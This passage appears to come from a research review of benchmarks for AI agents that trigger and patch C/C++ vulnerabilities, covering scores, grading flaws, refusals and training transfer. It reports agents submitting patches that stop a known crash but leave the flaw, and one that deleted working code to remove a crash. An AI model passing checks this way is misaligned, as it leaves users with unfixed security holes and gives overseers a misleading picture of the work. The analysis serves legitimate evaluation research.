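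Time limits have a similar effect. On SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per vulnerability, and Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344. It solved 106 in total, compared with 201 for GPT-5.5. Among the Linux runs that finished, Opus 4.6 solved 91.2% and GPT-5.5 solved 83.2%. The finished runs may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was the better model, but a low triggering score can result from slow work as well as from mistakes.

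Patching seems to need a much smaller budget than reproduction. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit on their own patching benchmark from $5 to $25 per task, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A crash log gives an agent a place to start, and without one the agent may spend most of its budget on code that has nothing wrong with it.

This is also why the triggering column shouldn't be read as a reproduction score. In the end-to-end setting, the agent must also find a vulnerability, and any crash counts. The last column is much lower than the others because many agents found and fixed a different vulnerability in the same program. A fairer test of the two skills would give the reproducing agent the vulnerability description, as CyberGym's main setting does, but Shi and colleagues didn't run that test on these tasks.

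In the newer end-to-end runs, agents that triggered a vulnerability went on to patch it 92–97% of the time, compared with 83–87% for vulnerabilities that the benchmark supplied. Agents seem able to fix the vulnerabilities they can trigger. By then, they have read the code and built the input, so they probably understand the flaw.

But the agent also chose those vulnerabilities, and presumably ended up with the easier ones. The older models patched a smaller share of the vulnerabilities they triggered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code patched about 59% of the ones it had triggered, compared with 77.4% of those it was given, perhaps because triggering them first had used up the budget.

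An agent's ability to fix a vulnerability is poor evidence that it can find and trigger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro patched 83.0% of the vulnerabilities when given an input, but on its own it triggered something in fewer than half of the programs.

### How security patches fail

In the 2025 SEC-bench experiments, many patches failed before anyone could ask whether they fixed the flaw. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

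| Failure | Typical cause |
|---|---|
| No patch | The agent read so much code that it ran out of tokens |
| Badly formatted patch | Repeated attempts had made the patch very large |
| Code that doesn't compile | Mismatched types or faulty use of pointers |
| A patch that compiles but doesn't stop the crash | The agent had misjudged the cause |

The three scaffolds failed in different ways. Badly formatted patches made up 62% of OpenHands' failures, and for one flaw in the multimedia software GPAC, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines where the other two scaffolds changed fewer than 10. Aider never produced a badly formatted patch, because it uses the version-control tool Git to generate patches, but it more often produced no patch at all. SWE-agent mostly wrote patches that didn't compile or didn't work. It traced one flaw in mruby to a single file, while the reference patch changed three.

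These failures make SEC-bench's patching scores hard to use as a measure of understanding, because an agent that has the right idea for a patch but submits it in the wrong file format scores zero, just like an agent that doesn't know how to fix the vulnerability.

With current models, the more common problem is a patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. Shi and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of successful patches in CyberGym-E2E only added a check where the sanitizer had reported the crash. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the crash's stack trace. On the 92 tasks where the developers had made their fix outside those functions, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function in the trace.

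In CVE-2022-1276, another flaw in mruby, the agent's patch stopped the known input from causing a crash but did not fix the underlying error. mruby compiles a program, then runs it on a virtual machine. For certain assignments with many arguments, the compiler failed to pack the arguments into an array, and the virtual machine then read an ordinary value as if it were an array. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check to the virtual machine routine that had crashed. Other routines had no such check, and some inputs that never crashed would still give wrong results.

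Writing a patch at the crash site takes little more knowledge than writing a triggering input, since both require knowing where the program fails and on what kind of value. The developers' patch also required knowing which part of the program had violated an assumption that other parts relied on. If a grader accepts patches at the crash site, the patching task resembles reproduction more than real repair does.

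A patch's location alone doesn't prove that the patch is bad. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) runs patched programs on hidden inputs and compares their behaviour with that of the maintainers' version. In the smart-card software OpenSC, short local patches from three models passed, although the maintainers had made a broader fix in other files. In the XML library libxml2, a patch near the symptom failed, while GPT-5.5's patch elsewhere in the code passed.

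Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch bad patches. It has 213 C and C++ vulnerabilities whose developer fix lies outside the stack trace. A patch must prevent crashes on the known input and on related inputs found by fuzzing. It must then pass the project's tests and give the same output as a reference patch on harmless inputs. The table shows four of the 11 agents tested and the average.

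| Agent | Stopped the known input | Stopped the related inputs too | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Checking each patch with a single input inflated the average score by a factor of 1.83. It also put GPT-5 well ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though Gemini wrote slightly more good patches. Agents probably patch everyday vulnerabilities more successfully than these scores suggest, because PatchBench deliberately excludes cases where the fix belongs at the point of the crash.

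Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known input but failed in some other way, 41 added a local check that was too narrow. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays. Some patches prevented the crash but changed what the program does. Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, which reads 3D models, and the program then returned a different number of faces. One system removed the crash in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Less often, a patch rejected valid inputs along with the malicious one.

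Comparing outputs with one reference patch could reject correct patches, as SWE-bench's overspecified tests do. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and judged all 18 wrong. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

Agents may recall some good patches from memory. About 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench were nearly the same as the developers', by a similarity measure that ignores comments and the wording of messages, compared with 11% for models that saw only the vulnerable code and had no tools. Shen and colleagues suspect that the agents' extra context helps a model recall the patch. It could equally help a model work the patch out, and the result could still match the developers' because a missing bounds check often has only one natural repair.

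The PatchBench scores suggest that memorization isn't the main explanation for SEC-bench's 97.3%. Shen and colleagues moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer applied. The best agents still stopped the known input from triggering the vulnerability 97% of the time.

### How grading and refusals widen the gap

Single-input checks inflate patching scores. Triggering scores can be too low when a strict check rejects valid inputs. On SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues compared a strict two-build check with a language model that read the output from the vulnerable, patched and latest builds. The strict check would have rejected 204 of the 464 successes they confirmed across all agents. For one kernel flaw, CVE-2023-31248, a valid input also triggered a related bug that the patch hadn't fixed, so the patched build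 failed too.

Their strict check required the patched build to exit cleanly, which browsers and kernels often don't do, so CyberGym probably rejects far fewer valid inputs than their check did. CyberGym-E2E errs toward leniency because it counts any crash. Still, when a benchmark tests patches with a single input but applies a strict rule to triggering inputs, as the original SEC-bench did, some of the gap between the two scores comes from the grading.

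Refusals distort the comparison more among the newest models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra would help with patches at its release but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, and in November the model scored 41.07% on CyberBench, which combines 60 triggering tasks with 56 patching tasks. If the two halves count equally, 46 correct patches and no triggering inputs would produce exactly this score, as would a few other combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31% on the same benchmark, although GPT-6 Astra was better at triggering vulnerabilities in OpenAI's own tests on SEC-bench Pro.

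## Does training or tooling for issue resolution carry over to reproduction?

Tools built for coding agents carry over to reproduction fairly well, but it is still unknown whether training does. Models tuned for SWE-bench did very badly on CyberGym in 2025. Nobody seems to have tested the same models without the tuning, so we can't tell from their scores whether it helped, hurt or made no difference.

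Six of the eight steps in reproduction also occur in issue resolution in some form, so an agent trained on issue resolution should have some advantage in reproduction from its practice at searching a repository and learning from failed runs.

### Three models tuned for SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues ran 11 models on CyberGym in the OpenHands scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps per vulnerability. Three of these were 32-billion-parameter models that their developers had trained to resolve SWE-bench issues in OpenHands. The table shows these three and five of the general models.

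| Model | Tuned for SWE-bench? | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 17.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | No | 2.5% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Yes | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | 1.9% |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | Yes | 1.7% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | Yes | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned models generalise poorly and that the two benchmarks complement each other. The benchmarks are complementary in that a good SWE-bench score didn't guarantee a good CyberGym score. But showing that SWE-bench training fails to transfer requires comparing the same model before and after tuning, and their list of model versions includes no untuned 32B model. Tuning would have quadrupled R2E-Gym's score if its base model scored 0.5%, but halved it if the base model scored 4%.

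Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general model, is a rough substitute for the missing control. It has about seven times more parameters than the tuned models, though it uses only 22 billion at a time. It reproduced about 29 vulnerabilities, compared with about 30 for R2E-Gym and 26 for OpenHands-LM. By that standard, these two tuned models did about as well as expected for open models of the time. Comparing them with Claude Sonnet 4 mostly shows that Sonnet 4 was a much stronger model.

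SWE-Gym's score of 0.1% is harder to excuse, since it amounts to only one or two vulnerabilities. On the JPEG flaw in SerenityOS, it hit errors trying to read a file at the wrong path. The other two tuned models and Qwen3 got further on that flaw, but they kept generating malformed images without working out which ones would trigger it. On this vulnerability, at least, tuned and untuned models got stuck on the same steps, which models don't practise on SWE-bench.

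A low score can also come from behaviour that has little to do with finding or triggering bugs. For example, o4-mini scored 2.5% partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

CyberGym's pass-or-fail grading could also hide a real benefit. Suppose a model finds the right code for half of the vulnerabilities and builds a working input for 3% of those, so it reproduces 1.5% overall. If tuning raises its localization rate to 80% and changes nothing else, the score rises only to 2.4%. A large improvement in a shared step would therefore look negligible in a table of final scores.

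### A closer comparison on security contests

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper control in *Cyber-Zero*. They compared SWE-agent-LM, another model tuned for issue resolution, with Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model of the same size, on 323 challenges from capture-the-flag contests. The 32B version of SWE-agent-LM resolves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, according to the *Kimi-Dev* paper (2025). Zhuo and colleagues then gave both models the same security training, using 9,464 simulated contest runs that a language model had generated from participants' written solutions.

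| Model | Solved before security training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0% | 16.7% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the first column that debugging skills don't transfer to security. I doubt that conclusion, or at least its strength, because of the last column.

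 The coding models nearly caught up after a short course of security training, so they had probably not lost much underlying ability.

The 7B coding model solved nothing at first because it often couldn't follow the instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to severe overfitting to software engineering tasks. The 32B model solved about 34 fewer challenges than Qwen2.5, and 31 of those were in InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level contests. On the two harder sets, it solved 10 of 232 challenges and Qwen2.5 solved 13. Narrow tuning seems to have hurt performance on an unfamiliar kind of task, and the coding training gave no visible advantage after the security training either.

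The comparison still isn't a before-and-after test, because SWE-agent-LM was tuned from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code. Contest challenges also differ from reproduction. More than a third of the 323 were cryptography or forensics puzzles, which seldom require an agent to navigate a large codebase.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has the same gap. Code World Model is a 32B model for writing code and reasoning about it, and it competes with larger models on software engineering benchmarks. Meta compared its security abilities with those of three larger open models, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had ten attempts per challenge.

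| Test | Code World Model | The three larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench contest challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7–11 |
| Hack The Box practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of intermediate steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9–54.2% |
| Exploits of compiled programs, out of 12 | 1 | 1–2 |

The 32B model's results could be used to argue for or against transfer. It matched the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder on Cybench but completed the fewest steps on the Hack The Box machines. Meta didn't run these tests on a version without the code training, and none of them involves reproducing a known vulnerability from its description. The report therefore provides little evidence about transfer, though it is useful for its intended purpose of judging the risk of releasing the model.

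### Coding scaffolds and security scaffolds

The evidence on tooling is better because Wang and colleagues kept the model the same. They ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym with four scaffolds, at an average cost of about $2 per vulnerability.

| Scaffold | Built for | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Coding | 9.4% |
| Cybench's agent | Security contests | 9.0% |
| Codex | Coding | 7.4% |
| EnIGMA | Security contests | 7.2% |

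The coding scaffolds averaged 8.4% and the security scaffolds 8.1%, so a scaffold's intended purpose made almost no difference. Most of the common commands in all four scaffolds were for searching and browsing files. In OpenHands and Codex, more than a quarter of all commands listed a folder's contents, while agents in the security scaffolds wrote more Python scripts. This supports counting repository search as a shared step, since tools designed for searching code to fix issues worked just as well for reproduction.

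The four scaffolds' combined score was 18.4%. This is roughly halfway between the 9.4% they would have scored if they had all succeeded on the same vulnerabilities and the about 29% they would have scored if their successes had been independent.

Trying again can raise a score even when the scaffold stays the same. When Zhuo and colleagues gave one of their security-trained models two tries instead of one at a set of university-level contest challenges, its score rose from 7.7% to 9.6% with no change of scaffold. Wang and colleagues didn't run a single scaffold four times, so it's unclear how much of the 18.4% came from coding and security scaffolds contributing different skills and how much came from the extra attempts.

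A coding scaffold may still be little better than a plain command line for reproducing CVEs. On *BountyBench*, switching o3 to the Codex scaffold greatly improved its patches but barely changed its exploits.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) uses one general framework for both SWE-bench Verified and CyberGym, and reports the top CyberGym score among open-source agents. The paper credits the framework's design, not security-specific guidance. The CyberGym agent had only a command line and a to-do list as tools, but step 10, the final check, still needed its own code. A second model call compares the agent's summary with the vulnerability description, and the system resubmits each successful input several times to rule out crashes that happen only by chance.

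### Training on vulnerabilities

Studies from 2026 have the before-and-after comparison that the older ones lack, but they train on security tasks, not on ordinary issues.

In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,034 vulnerabilities into real C and C++ projects and recorded models repairing them. They then trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the successful runs, each time using runs from models at least as strong as the one being trained. The largest Gemma, with 31 billion parameters, patched 72.7% of a 150-task SEC-bench set after training, up from 58.0%.

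All the trained models also improved on PatchEval, a set of vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, although their training included none of these languages. The gain was sometimes tiny (0.2 points in one case), but the 12B model's score rose from 3.9% to as much as 12.8%. Training can therefore carry over to other languages to some extent, and the SWE-bench models' training on Python probably doesn't fully explain their low CyberGym scores.

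Some of what the models learned belongs to step 9. Before training, the 12B model ran a check after editing in only 20.7% of tasks. After training with one of its two teachers, it did so in 82.7%, while its success rate on the tasks it checked stayed flat. Nearly all of its improvement therefore came from testing its work more often. A reproducer needs the same habit, so this kind of learning is the most likely to carry over, but Lbath and colleagues tested only patching.

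Their results also show that tuning can make a model worse. The 12B model scored 8.7% untrained but only 3.6% after training on just 220 runs. The smallest model improved overall after training with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, but it no longer solved any of the nine tasks it could solve before. Tuning may also have lowered SWE-Gym's score to 0.1%, but without its base model's score this is a guess.

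*CyberFactory* (2026) reports the clearest gain in reproduction. Yang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a mixture of reproduction, vulnerability patching and security questions. The model's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1% with the same scaffold and a one-hour limit per task.

This result can't show whether the patching practice helped, because Yang and colleagues didn't train a version without it. The changes in the model's behaviour suggest that the reproduction practice mattered more. Across all runs, the trained model compiled programs with a sanitizer 1,795 times, up from 155, and submitted five or more inputs in 2.0% of runs, down from 10.4%. It had learned to test an input itself before submitting it. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular projects, since much of the training material came from OSS-Fuzz, which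 is also the source of CyberGym's vulnerabilities.

The general model scored 29.6% before Yang and colleagues gave it any security training, whereas Qwen3-235B, from the same family, had scored 1.9% a year earlier. Better coding ability is a plausible cause of the improvement. But the scaffolds and time limits differed, and Qwen's developers may have included security tasks in their own training, so this is only weak evidence for transfer.

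There is little evidence that training or tooling for reproduction carries over to issue resolution. *AuraForge* (2026) turned vulnerability fixes into 679 training tasks with tests that imitate attacks, and training on them improved the security of an agent's code and how well it worked. But in those tasks the agent writes code rather than an input that triggers the vulnerability. Du and colleagues' planner, trained only for reproduction, helped more than one model, but they did not test it on issue resolution.

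### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on a single coding skill, such as localization, editing or test writing, and compares its reproduction scores before and after. A good experiment would train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, with the same amount of training for each copy and all of it in C and C++.

| Practice | What a higher reproduction score would suggest |
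|---|---|
| None | (Baseline) |
| Command-line work unrelated to bugs | General practice with tools helps |
| Finding the code responsible for an issue | Localization carries over |
| Writing reproduction tests | Practice at triggering ordinary bugs carries over |
| Editing code when given the location | Learning to fix bugs helps an agent trigger them |
| Complete issue resolution | The whole task carries over |
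| CVE reproduction | (Shows how much direct practice can achieve) |

The copy trained on unrelated command-line work matters because any practice as an agent may teach a model to use its tools and keep going. Let G be that copy's reproduction rate, I the rate after practice at issue resolution, and D the rate after direct practice at reproduction. The amount of transfer is then

T = (I − G) / (D − G)

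as long as direct practice helps, so that D is greater than G. A T of 0 would mean that issue resolution taught nothing useful for reproduction beyond general tool use, and a T of 1 would mean that it was as good as direct practice. A negative T would mean that it did harm.

The base model should reproduce perhaps 30% of the vulnerabilities, as Qwen 3.5 did, because a 2% rate would give too few successes to compare. The test also has to be large. The difference between two copies of the model would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 200 vulnerabilities, compared with about 3 with all 1,507 in CyberGym. The training and test projects should not overlap.

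Researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment now with the CyberForge vulnerabilities, which each come with a triggering input and a clean version of the code. One copy of a model would learn to patch the vulnerabilities and another to trigger them, and then both would attempt reproduction on other projects. The graders should record whether each agent found the right function, reached it with an input, and caused the right crash. Otherwise, a failure to build the input could again hide an improvement in localization.
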